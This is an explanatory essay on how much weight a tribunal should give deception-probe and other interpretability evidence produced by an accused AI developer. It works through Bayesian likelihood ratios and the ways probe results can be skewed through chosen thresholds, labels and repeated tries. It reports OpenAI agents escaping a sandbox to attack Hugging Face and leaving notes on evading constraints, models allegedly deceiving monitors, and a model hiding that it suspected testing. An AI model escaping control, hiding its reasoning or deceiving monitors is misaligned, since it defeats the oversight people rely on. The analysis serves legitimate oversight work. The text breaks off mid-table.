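# How much weight to give interpretability evidence produced by the accused AI developer

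## What evidence is in dispute, and what does a likelihood ratio measure?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model while it works. Interpretability evidence is evidence about a model's internal states, as opposed to its outputs and actions. Suppose a model told someone something false, and a regulator or a court wants to know whether it lied or made a mistake. The transcript may not help, because a lie and an honest mistake can use exactly the same words. A measurement of the model's internal state might tell the two apart.

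Outsiders can often gather their own evidence about an AI system's actions. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own testing until days later. But nobody at Hugging Face could have measured what went on inside the models. That requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep private. So when an accusation that a developer broke a rule depends on a model's internal state, the accused usually controls the access needed to measure it. The fact-finder (the judge, jury or regulator who determines what happened)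 must then decide how much weight to give the developer's measurements.

### What can be read from inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activations. They contain a great deal of information about what the model is doing, but a person can't read that information just by looking at the numbers.

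A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher records activations from runs in which the model lies and runs in which it is honest, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. If the formula's score for a new run passes a threshold the researcher has chosen, the result is a flagged reading, meaning that the test found a sign of the alleged internal state. Otherwise it is a clear reading. Because a probe gives something close to a yes or a no, with error rates, it is the easiest kind of interpretability evidence to reason about in numbers.

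Other tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the idea that a description must contain some of the information in an activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

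Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed that it was being tested and did not say so. This matters to an inspector because good behaviour during an inspection is less informative if the model has recognised the inspection. The tool usually gets the theme of a passage right, but it can invent details, such as naming a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. Because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared more often on test transcripts than on real users' conversations, and less often once the researchers had made the tests more realistic. They also edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and fed the change back into the model,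 which then altered its rhyme about half the time. These results are decent support for using such tools to decide what to investigate, but much weaker support for offering a single generated sentence at a hearing as proof of what a model believed.

Both kinds of tool need a trace, which is the record of one model run. It consists of the transcript, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sent to other software) and, if the developer stored them, the activations. If the developer did not store the activations, it can usually recompute them by running the saved text through the same version of the model, so an order to preserve records is much more useful if it covers the weights. Parties can also submit traces as ordinary documents, which a tribunal reads much as it would read an employee's emails.

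### The disputes in California

A model's deception can matter legally under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish and follow a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert safety controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that fails to report, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law relies heavily on what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as trusting companies to manage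 risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims.

The first public accusation under the statute came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that acts deceptively or hides its capabilities. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, but replied that the framework requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown this autonomy in "proxy evaluations" or in its internal experts' judgement. It conceded that the framework's wording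 was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy.

Neither side appears to have relied on interpretability evidence, but the argument follows a familiar pattern in which a company answers an accusation with tests that it chose, ran and interpreted. Nolan mentions no formal complaint to the state, and in February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No outcome appears to have become public since.

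The larger dispute concerns the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. SB 53 has little bearing on the attack itself because, as KQED reported, the law's reporting duty excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when the agents got out.

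Much of what the state knows comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* reports the company's reply that it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe.

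Interpretability evidence plays no visible part in this suit so far. Bonta's introduction to the complaint rests on what the agents did, what OpenAI promised and what OpenAI later admitted, and press accounts of the remaining allegations mention no probes or activations. Some of those allegations come close to questions about internal states. For example, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI could one day use evidence from a probe to answer a charge like that.

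Traces are already in dispute. The attorneys general of 15 states have demanded OpenAI's records of the incident, citing notes in which an agent told future agents how to escape the company's constraints (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The case had not reached discovery the day after it was filed, when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described it as still at the stage of allegations. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

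### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer does put a clear reading before a tribunal. The standard way to express how far it should move anyone is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two probabilities. Prior odds of 1 to 4 that a developer complied mean that, before seeing the new evidence, the fact-finder thinks breach four times as probable as compliance. Posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio (LR) connects them:

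LR = P(evidence | the developer complied) / P(evidence | the developer breached)

The vertical bar means "given that". With compliance on top, an LR above 1 favours compliance and an LR below 1 favours breach. An LR of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks. Forensic scientists often put guilt on top, as *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) does, so in their work an LR above 1 favours guilt.

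Suppose a developer's model gave false answers to a team of inspectors. Everyone accepts the transcript, but the inspectors say the model knowingly deceived them, which would breach the rule, while the developer says it was mistaken, which would not. The developer runs its deception probe on the model's activations from the inspection, and the probe detects no deception.

Two error rates determine what the reading is worth on its face. The false alarm rate, α, is the chance of a flagged reading given compliance. The miss rate, β, is the chance of a clear reading given breach. The developer states that both are 0.05. A clear reading then has probability 1 − α = 0.95 if the developer complied and β = 0.05 if it breached, and

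face-value LR = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

If the fact-finder began with even odds, a clear reading from the probe moves them to 19 to 1 in favour of compliance, a probability of 95 per cent. In 200 such cases, 100 compliant and 100 in breach, the probe would give a clear reading in 95 of the compliant cases and 5 of the breaches, so 95 of the 100 clear readings would come from developers who complied.

The result matches the probe's stated accuracy of 95 per cent only because the starting odds were even. A fact-finder who began at odds of 1 to 4 in favour of compliance would end at 19 to 4, or about 83 per cent, and one who began at 1 to 19 would end at even odds. A likelihood ratio of 19 is strong evidence from a single test. In a civil case, where the accuser generally has to show that breach is more likely than not, the inspectors would need other evidence strong enough to make breach more than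 19 times as probable as compliance before the probe's result is counted.

The strength of a clear reading depends almost entirely on the claim that the miss rate is low, meaning that a guilty model would seldom produce such a reading. If the false alarm rate were actually 0.10, the LR would fall only from 19 to 18, but if the miss rate were actually 0.10, the LR would halve to 9.5.

### What the developer controls, and what a discount is

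That claim is also the one the accused developer is best placed to affect, and it can do so at three points. It trains the probe, choosing the examples of lying used in training and setting the threshold. It selects the traces, and so decides which runs anyone examines. It also runs the tests, choosing the settings and number of attempts, and reports the result. This control is neither unusual nor sinister. Anthropic staff built the text-generating tool that Anthropic used to audit its own model, and OpenAI chose the proxy tests that it cited against the Midas Project. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 has to do with what a company disclosed, and choosing what to disclose is the same kind of control as choosing traces.

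The face-value LR does not account for any of that. It is the number the stated error rates would justify if a neutral party had done the work. Lund and Iyer argue that the LR in Bayes' rule belongs to the person making the decision and that nothing in the theory permits substituting an expert's LR, so a fact-finder need not accept the face-value figure. They are writing about impartial forensic examiners, and they want even those examiners to explain how much the figure depends on their own assumptions. An accused party's figure deserves at least as much scrutiny.

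Their algebra also shows where the problem arises. "Breach" covers several scenarios, and the probability of a clear reading given breach is an average across them, weighted by how plausible the fact-finder finds each one. The model may have lied in the way the probe learned to detect, it may have lied in some other way, or the developer may have left out the trace that would have raised a flag. A stated miss rate of 0.05 applies only to breaches that resemble the developer's test cases.

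A discount moves the likelihood ratio (LR) towards 1 to account for how the evidence arose. Its size depends on how likely a clear report would have been whatever the truth. An accusation alone doesn't justify a discount, because it changes neither of the probabilities in the ratio. If the same clear reading came from a probe that the developer had not trained, on traces it had not picked, in a test it had not run, these grounds for a discount would disappear, however serious the charge. Other evidence that the developer broke the rule belongs in the prior odds, and lowering the LR for it as well would count it twice. A discount also doesn't turn a clear reading into evidence of guilt. If the developer would have reported a clear reading no matter what had happened, the LR falls from 19 to 1, and a fact-finder who began at even odds stays there.

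## How does doubt about the source change a likelihood ratio?

A fact-finder usually can't tell whether a developer's clear report deserves the face-value LR of 19 or an LR of 1, so must allow for both. Forensic scientists faced a similar problem with DNA evidence, and their solution needs only small changes to work for probes.

### Laboratory errors in DNA evidence

Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches a stain from a crime scene. A simple model assumes that the laboratory is certain to report a match if the suspect left the stain. If someone else left it, a reported match can arise in two ways. The suspect may happen to share the profile, and the chance of this coincidence is the random match probability, RMP. Otherwise the profiles differ, but the laboratory may report a match anyway, perhaps because a technician switched two samples. The chance of a reported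 match when the profiles differ is the false positive probability, FPP. Adding the two routes together gives

LR = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

Here a high LR favours the view that the suspect left the stain.

If laboratories never made mistakes, a match on a profile that one person in a billion shares would give an LR of a billion. But if a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between different profiles, the LR is only about 1,000. This is because the formula adds the error rate to the probability of a coincidental match, and a thousandth plus a billionth is still about a thousandth. A more discriminating DNA test hardly helps, since replacing a one-in-a-million profile with a one-in-a-billion profile raises the LR only from 999 to 1,000. If the police had found the suspect by searching a large database, and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, the match would bring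 the odds only to even.

*False positives in DNA identification 4*, a post on a blog about Bayesian statistics, compares this formula, which dates from 2003, with a more general one by Buckleton, Bright and Taylor. They separate the chance that an error occurs, e, from the chance that an error leads to a reported match, k:

LR = [1 − (1 − k)e] / [RMP × (1 − e) + ke]

If every error leads to a reported match, k is 1 and the general formula reduces to the earlier one, with e in place of FPP. Suppose 1 test in 100 has an error. For the one-in-a-billion profile, the LR is about 100 if every error leads to a reported match, and about 990 if only a tenth do.

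The effect of doubt about the source therefore depends on how often an error would produce the report the fact-finder has received. The same is true of a deception probe, where the most damaging fault is one that makes every run show no sign of deception.

### The discounted likelihood ratio

The counterpart of a laboratory error is a truth-independent report, which is a clear report that the developer would have made whether it had complied or breached. Someone may have invented the result, staff may have adjusted the settings until the flags went away, or the developer may have built, in good faith, a test it could not fail. Let r₀ be the chance of a truth-independent report if the developer complied, and r₁ the chance if it breached.

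If the developer complied, a clear report can arise in two ways. With probability r₀ it is truth-independent. With probability 1 − r₀ it depends on the probe, which then gives a clear reading with probability 1 − α. If the developer breached, the report is truth-independent with probability r₁, and otherwise the probe has to miss the deception, which it does with probability β. Dividing the first total by the second gives

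discounted LR = [r₀ + (1 − r₀)(1 − α)] / [r₁ + (1 − r₁)β]

In the inspectors' case, α and β are both 0.05. Suppose the fact-finder puts r₀ and r₁ at 0.2, a figure chosen here only for illustration. The top of the fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96 and the bottom is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, so

discounted LR = 0.96 / 0.24 = 4.0

Out of 100 compliant developers, 96 would report a clear reading, and so would 24 out of 100 developers in breach. Only 4 of those 24 reports would be due to the probe missing the breach. A fact-finder who started at even odds would be 80 per cent confident in compliance after a clear report, compared with 95 per cent using the face-value likelihood ratio.

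If the developer improves the probe until its miss rate is 0.001, the face-value LR jumps from 19 to 950, but the discounted LR rises only from 4.0 to about 4.8. Even a perfect probe would raise it only to 5. The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below r₁, so the discounted LR has a ceiling of 1/r₁. The table shows how quickly the discounted LR approaches this ceiling.

| Chance of a truth-independent report (r₀ = r₁) | LR if β = 0.05 | LR if β = 0.001 | Ceiling (1/r₁) |
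|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 950 | none |
| 0.01 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |

A developer that wants its evidence to count therefore has more to gain from making its reports trustworthy than from making its probe more accurate. Halving the chance of a report that doesn't depend on the truth, from 0.2 to 0.1, raises the likelihood ratio from 4.0 to 6.6, which is more than a perfect probe could achieve with that chance still at 0.2. The ceiling also means that if the prior odds of compliance are 1 to 19, no single clear report can make compliance more likely than not unless r₁ is below about 5 per cent.

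### Why r₁ may be larger than r₀

The chance that a developer makes a truth-independent report can itself depend on the truth. The truth doesn't affect the report's content, but it can affect the motive for making one. A developer has a reason to change the probe's settings and try again if its first, private run raised flags, but not if that run came out clear. Fraud and motivated retesting are therefore more likely after a breach, which makes r₁ larger than r₀. An accidental design flaw that predates the inspection adds about equally to both, because it would be there whether or not the model lied.

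r₁ matters far more than r₀. If r₀ falls from 0.2 to zero, the LR moves only from 4.0 to 3.96, because a compliant developer would probably have got a clear reading anyway. If r₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while r₀ stays at 0.2, the LR drops to 2.2. A fact-finder with limited time should therefore concentrate on how likely it is that this developer would still have reported a clear reading if the model had lied.

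Equal values of r can lower the LR towards 1 but never below it, whereas unequal values can in principle make a clear report evidence of breach. For this to happen with a single reading in the inspectors' case, r₁ would have to be above about 0.95. The fact-finder would therefore need to be almost certain that a guilty developer would produce a clear report regardless, and few real cases will come near that level of certainty.

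### Suspiciously perfect results

A long series of clear readings can count against a developer much more easily, because honest tests make mistakes. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through a similar problem with police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks the suspect 52 per cent of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13 per cent if innocent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

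No number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt from even odds to 95 per cent. The first few witnesses strengthen the case, but each additional one weakens it, because a long unanimous series is very unlikely from fallible witnesses and quite likely from a biased line-up. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges unanimously condemned them to death.

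In the line-up example, bias is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so a very long unanimous series brings the LR back to 1 but not below it. The same paper also covers failures that are more common under one hypothesis, such as contamination in a chemical test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. If 80 per cent of contaminated pots are British, a long series of "British" results leaves the probability of British origin at 80 per cent, because by then the results are mainly evidence of contamination.

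The same reasoning can turn a developer's perfect record into evidence of breach. Suppose the model gave the inspectors 100 false answers, the inspectors say that all of them were lies, and the developer reports 100 clear readings. With a false alarm rate of 0.05, an honest probe should raise about five flags even if the model was only mistaken. The chance of no flags at all is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6 per cent. An honest probe would have almost no chance of missing 100 lies in a row. If r₀ is 0.1 and r₁ is 0.2, then

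LR ≈ [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006] / 0.2 ≈ 0.53

The perfect record favours breach by nearly two to one. A report of 95 clear readings and 5 flags would help the developer's case far more, but this may no longer hold once developers learn to add a few flags.

This result depends on two conditions. Truth-independent reports must be more likely after a breach; if r₀ and r₁ were both 0.2, the LR would be 1.02. An honest test must also be unlikely to produce a perfect record. The calculation assumes that the probe's false alarms are independent across answers. If they cluster in certain kinds of text that the inspection didn't include, 100 clear readings would not be surprising, even from an honest test.

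### Other models of unreliable sources

Philosophers' general models of such sources differ mainly in what they assume an unreliable source does. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the source has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable and a = 0.5, a positive report has an LR of 9. As a approaches 1, the LR falls to 5, which is the ceiling for r₁ = 0.2.

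The coin toss is a poor model of an accused developer, which would hardly choose at random between clearing and incriminating itself. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) criticises this randomizer assumption and treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. In its model, a positively biased source always gives a positive report, and the discount formula treats a truth-independent report the same way. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for systematic liars, who reliably report the opposite of the truth. The liar model doesn't fit an accused developer either, because a developer that had complied would have no reason to report a breach.

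Real bias often makes a clear result more likely without guaranteeing it. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, give the example of medical research, where a sponsored study is more likely to report that a drug works but may still report that it doesn't. Similarly, a developer that chooses a lenient threshold would still flag a strong enough sign of deception. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of biased testing, and that biased testing clears every compliant model but only half of the deceptive ones. The bottom of the fraction becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the LR is 6.9 instead of 4.0. The basic formula therefore gives too little weight to a clear result from a developer whose bias has limits, unless the fact-finder counts only the share of biased tests that would have read clear whether or not the model was deceptive.

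In all these models, a report changes what one should believe about its source as well as about the hypothesis. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) study this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account as a description of how people revise their trust in a source. In the inspectors' case, a fact-finder who starts at even odds and hears a clear report should raise the probability that the report is truth-independent from 20 to 33 per cent. One who starts at 1 to 4 against compliance should raise it to 52 per cent. Neither should then put the new figure back into the formula for the same report, because the LR of 4.0 already allows for the possibility that the report is truth-independent, and doing so would discount the report twice.

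### Three objections

The source of a report matters because the fact-finder has to rely on whoever made it, whereas anyone can check the steps of an argument. A developer's lawyers could call the discount an ad hominem, an attack on the speaker in place of an answer to the speaker's argument, but that objection doesn't fit a report. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, makes a similar distinction about testimony. For Dale, a juror learns only that a witness testified to something, which is compatible with both guilt and innocence because the witness may be mistaken or lying. In the inspectors' case, the tribunal learns that the developer reported a clear reading, and the probability of that report given breach depends on how the developer produces its reports.

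The discount also doesn't require anyone to think badly of the developer. The DNA formula applies an error rate to laboratories that nobody accuses of misconduct, and an honest team can build a test that cannot fail. If the developer hands over the model, the probe and the activations, and the tribunal's own expert recomputes the reading, the tribunal no longer has to take the developer's word for that step, so r should fall. The objection is valid against a fact-finder who sets r high merely because the developer is unpopular.

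The discount does not count distrust twice, once in the prior odds and again in the LR, because the prior odds concern the breach itself, while r concerns how the developer came to report what it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) also distinguishes the strength of evidence from the probability of a hypothesis given that evidence. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent is strong, even though the hypothesis remains less likely than not. Similarly, a fact-finder can think that a developer probably breached and still give its clear report an LR of 4.

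Sometimes one fact properly changes both the prior odds and the LR. Suppose the fact-finder starts at even odds, with r₀ and r₁ at 0.1, and then learns that the developer deleted the records of its earlier probe runs. If a developer in breach is twice as likely to delete them as a compliant one, the odds of compliance fall to 1 to 2. The deletion also makes it more probable that the developer kept rerunning the test until it got the result it wanted, so the fact-finder raises both values of r to 0.2, and the LR falls from 6.6 to 4.0. The final odds are 2 to 1 in favour of compliance.

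The fact-finder first estimates how probable a breach is given the deletion, then how probable the clear report was given the deletion and each version of the facts, so nothing is counted twice. The fact-finder would be double counting if they reasoned that the developer probably breached, that its report is therefore probably false, and that r should therefore be higher still.

The last objection comes from Lund and Iyer, who argue that an expert's LR can't stand in for the fact-finder's own. Their argument also applies to a discounted LR if someone else calculates it. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) explain that a fact-finder should instead treat the expert's number as new evidence and ask how probable that number was under each hypothesis. In their example, an expert reports an LR for glass fragments found on a burglary suspect's clothing. The recipient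 has never seen the expert's method tested and doesn't know what values it tends to give when the glass came from the broken window or from somewhere else. Under the assumptions Lund and Iyer choose for this person, even an extreme LR has little influence.

This objection is correct, and the discount formula is best understood as a way to act on it. The fact-finder has to supply all four inputs, including α and β, so the developer's stated 0.05 should enter the formula only if the fact-finder has good reason to believe it. Two reasonable people may reach different answers, such as 6.6 and 4.0, because they judge the developer's procedures differently. Lund and Iyer (2017) accept that a decision-maker may use an expert's LR if it is close enough to the decision-maker's own, but a face-value LR of 19 is not close to 4.0.

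The objection also affects what a tribunal should ask a developer to provide. In the glass example, the expert can gain influence by showing how the method performed in tests where a third party knew the right answer. As Lund and Iyer point out, someone who doesn't understand a technique for analysing glass can still understand that its users made no mistakes in 100 blind tests. Comparable results for a deception probe would be much more informative to a tribunal than an LR of 950 taken at face value. But if the accused developer also designed and ran those tests, the fact-finder must also decide how far to trust the error rates.

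## What changes when the developer trains the probe and runs the test?

The developer's stated miss rate of 0.05 can be accurate and still not apply to the inspectors' case, because an error rate describes how one probe performed at one threshold on one set of examples. The developer chose the probe, the threshold and the examples, and other choices would have given a different false alarm rate (α), miss rate (β), or both.

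### The choices behind a reading

The developer has to decide what counts as deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They distinguish this from trained reflexes, role-play and cases where a prompt has changed what the model believes. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably following a reflex. They argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A developer can therefore adopt a narrow definition in good faith and leave doubtful lies out of the set it uses to measure the miss rate, β. This lowers the stated β without making the probe more likely to catch the lie that the inspectors allege.

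Labels can also have flaws that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models play a game in which they should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. Two such probes for the same Llama model were right on every ally conversation in a validation set, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

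These scores are AUROCs. A deception probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Jayabahu's probes were ranking conversations by the secret bit, and a score of 0.080 means one of them usually got the order backwards. A developer could truthfully report perfect validation accuracy for either probe. The game is very simple, with one-character answers and the bit stated in the prompt, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

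The choice of training examples strongly affects a probe's performance. A common method is to show the model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes this way on a Gemma model and found that the wording of the instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance. On one set of lies told under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374 with the standard wording and 0.697 with the best alternative. The standard probe also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A developer that measures false alarms only on everyday conversations would miss this problem and report a lower α.

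The layer the probe reads explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in that experiment, which compared three layers. It mattered much more in Jayabahu's game, where several probes trained on ally conversations ranked the rival conversations perfectly at an earlier layer and almost perfectly backwards at the last one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the best layer depends on the behaviour and the data, so a tribunal has no standard layer to hold a developer to.

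If the developer raises the threshold so that α falls to 0.01 and β rises to 0.20, a clear reading becomes more likely whatever the truth, and its LR drops from 19 to about 5. The fact-finder can correct for this unaided if the developer reports both new rates. The main danger is that the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the score from the disputed run, or that the stated rates don't hold outside the developer's own tests.

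*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes probes whose expected rates didn't hold. One probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the data it was reading, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other probes, with thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent, gave false alarms in 19 to 20 per cent of cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and so treats the test as too small to be conclusive. But an all-clear from a probe that never catches anything has an LR of about 1, however good its AUROC.

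Gao also calculates that certifying a 5 per cent false alarm rate with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 59 independent innocent examples. The same arithmetic applies to misses. A probe that missed 5 per cent of lies would still catch 59 out of 59 about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect record on fewer than 59 lies can't establish with that confidence that β is below 0.05. Fifty-nine rewordings of one lie wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent.

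The developer also chooses what to compare the probe with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study that found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a language model's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights, the results from the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

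A developer that compared its probe only with guessing could therefore truthfully report that the probe did better, even if it was picking up only the wording of a text and nothing the model had learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to routinely test findings against randomised networks, though they call this a very low bar. Real findings can pass this test. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech were still distinguishable from the randomised comparison in the model's middle layers.

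### Reporting the best of several probes

The developer also decides when to stop testing. Suppose it runs m probes on the disputed activations and reports one that gives a clear reading. If the developer complied, it is almost certain to find one. If it breached, each probe has a 95 per cent chance of raising a flag, and if their misses are independent, the chance that all m raise one is (1 − β)^m. So

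P(at least one clear reading | breach) = 1 − (1 − β)^m

Suppose the developer trains several probes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the problem, and reports only one that gives a clear reading. With five probes, the chance that at least one misses the problem is about 23 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4.4. With 20 probes, the chance is 64 per cent and the ratio is 1.6. The developer can still truthfully say that the probe it reports has a miss rate of 5 per cent and gave a clear reading.

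Repeated testing is one way a clear report becomes truth-independent. Five tries raise the denominator of the LR as much as setting r₁ to 0.19 would, which is close to the 0.2 in the earlier illustration. A fact-finder who accounts for repeated testing through m should therefore leave it out of r₁ to avoid counting it twice.

Probes with similar training tend to miss the same lies, so extra tries are less useful to a developer in breach. If all the probes were effectively identical, the LR would stay at 19 however many the developer ran. Natarajan and colleagues sorted their deception probes into groups that behaved alike, and within those groups the scores correlated at roughly 0.53 to 0.85. The table applies these figures to the inspectors' case, assuming the probes' scores follow bell curves.

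| Probes tried (m) | LR if independent | LR if correlation is 0.53 | LR if correlation is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

The correlated figures may understate a developer's chance of getting a clear reading by trying several probes. Natarajan and colleagues calculated their correlations across honest and deceptive examples together, and probes that broadly agree across that mixture may agree less about which lies they miss. A developer with that goal would also do best to try probes that differ from one another.

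Only probes run on the disputed activations count towards m. Trying hundreds of designs during development is good engineering, and it doesn't weaken the evidence if the developer chooses one using other data and then measures its error rates on fresh examples. Choosing a design by its test score makes its error rates look lower than they are. Some charts in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) show the best of 64 runs on the test set. The paper discloses this and also includes averages, so readers can tell the best run from a typical one.

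If the developer doesn't disclose m, the fact-finder has to average over the possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer ran one probe, a 30 per cent chance that it ran five and a 20 per cent chance that it ran 20. If misses are independent, a clear report has a probability of 0.975 given compliance and 0.22 given breach. The LR is therefore 4.4, about the same as if they knew the developer had run five probes. Averaging the three LRs would wrongly give about 11, because it ignores the fact that a developer in breach is much more likely to have a clear reading to report if it ran many probes.

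The developer should disclose every result as well as the number of tries. If it ran two independent probes with the same error rates and only one flagged the run, the two readings cancel out and the LR is 1. Keeping a full log is little burden for a compliant developer, because its first probe would not flag the run 95 per cent of the time. A developer in breach would need 20 tries on average to get that result.

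### How probes perform on unfamiliar lies

Even if a developer honestly runs one probe once, the probe may miss a lie unlike those it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that four open models were instructed to tell, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying knowledge it had because the user had stated a harmful purpose. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the instructed lies to 0.67 on the other kinds. On one kind of lie, a Llama model's probes did no better than chance.

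Other tests have found smaller losses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 for probes on two unfamiliar insider-trading scenarios, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probe designs on a benchmark of 29 datasets, leaving one out of training at a time. The best design averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, and which design did best varied by dataset.

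An AUROC can be roughly converted to a likelihood ratio if scores for honest and deceptive runs follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold allows 5 per cent false alarms. On these assumptions, the probe in the inspectors' case has an AUROC of 0.99.

| Test | AUROC | Calculated miss rate | Calculated LR of a clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
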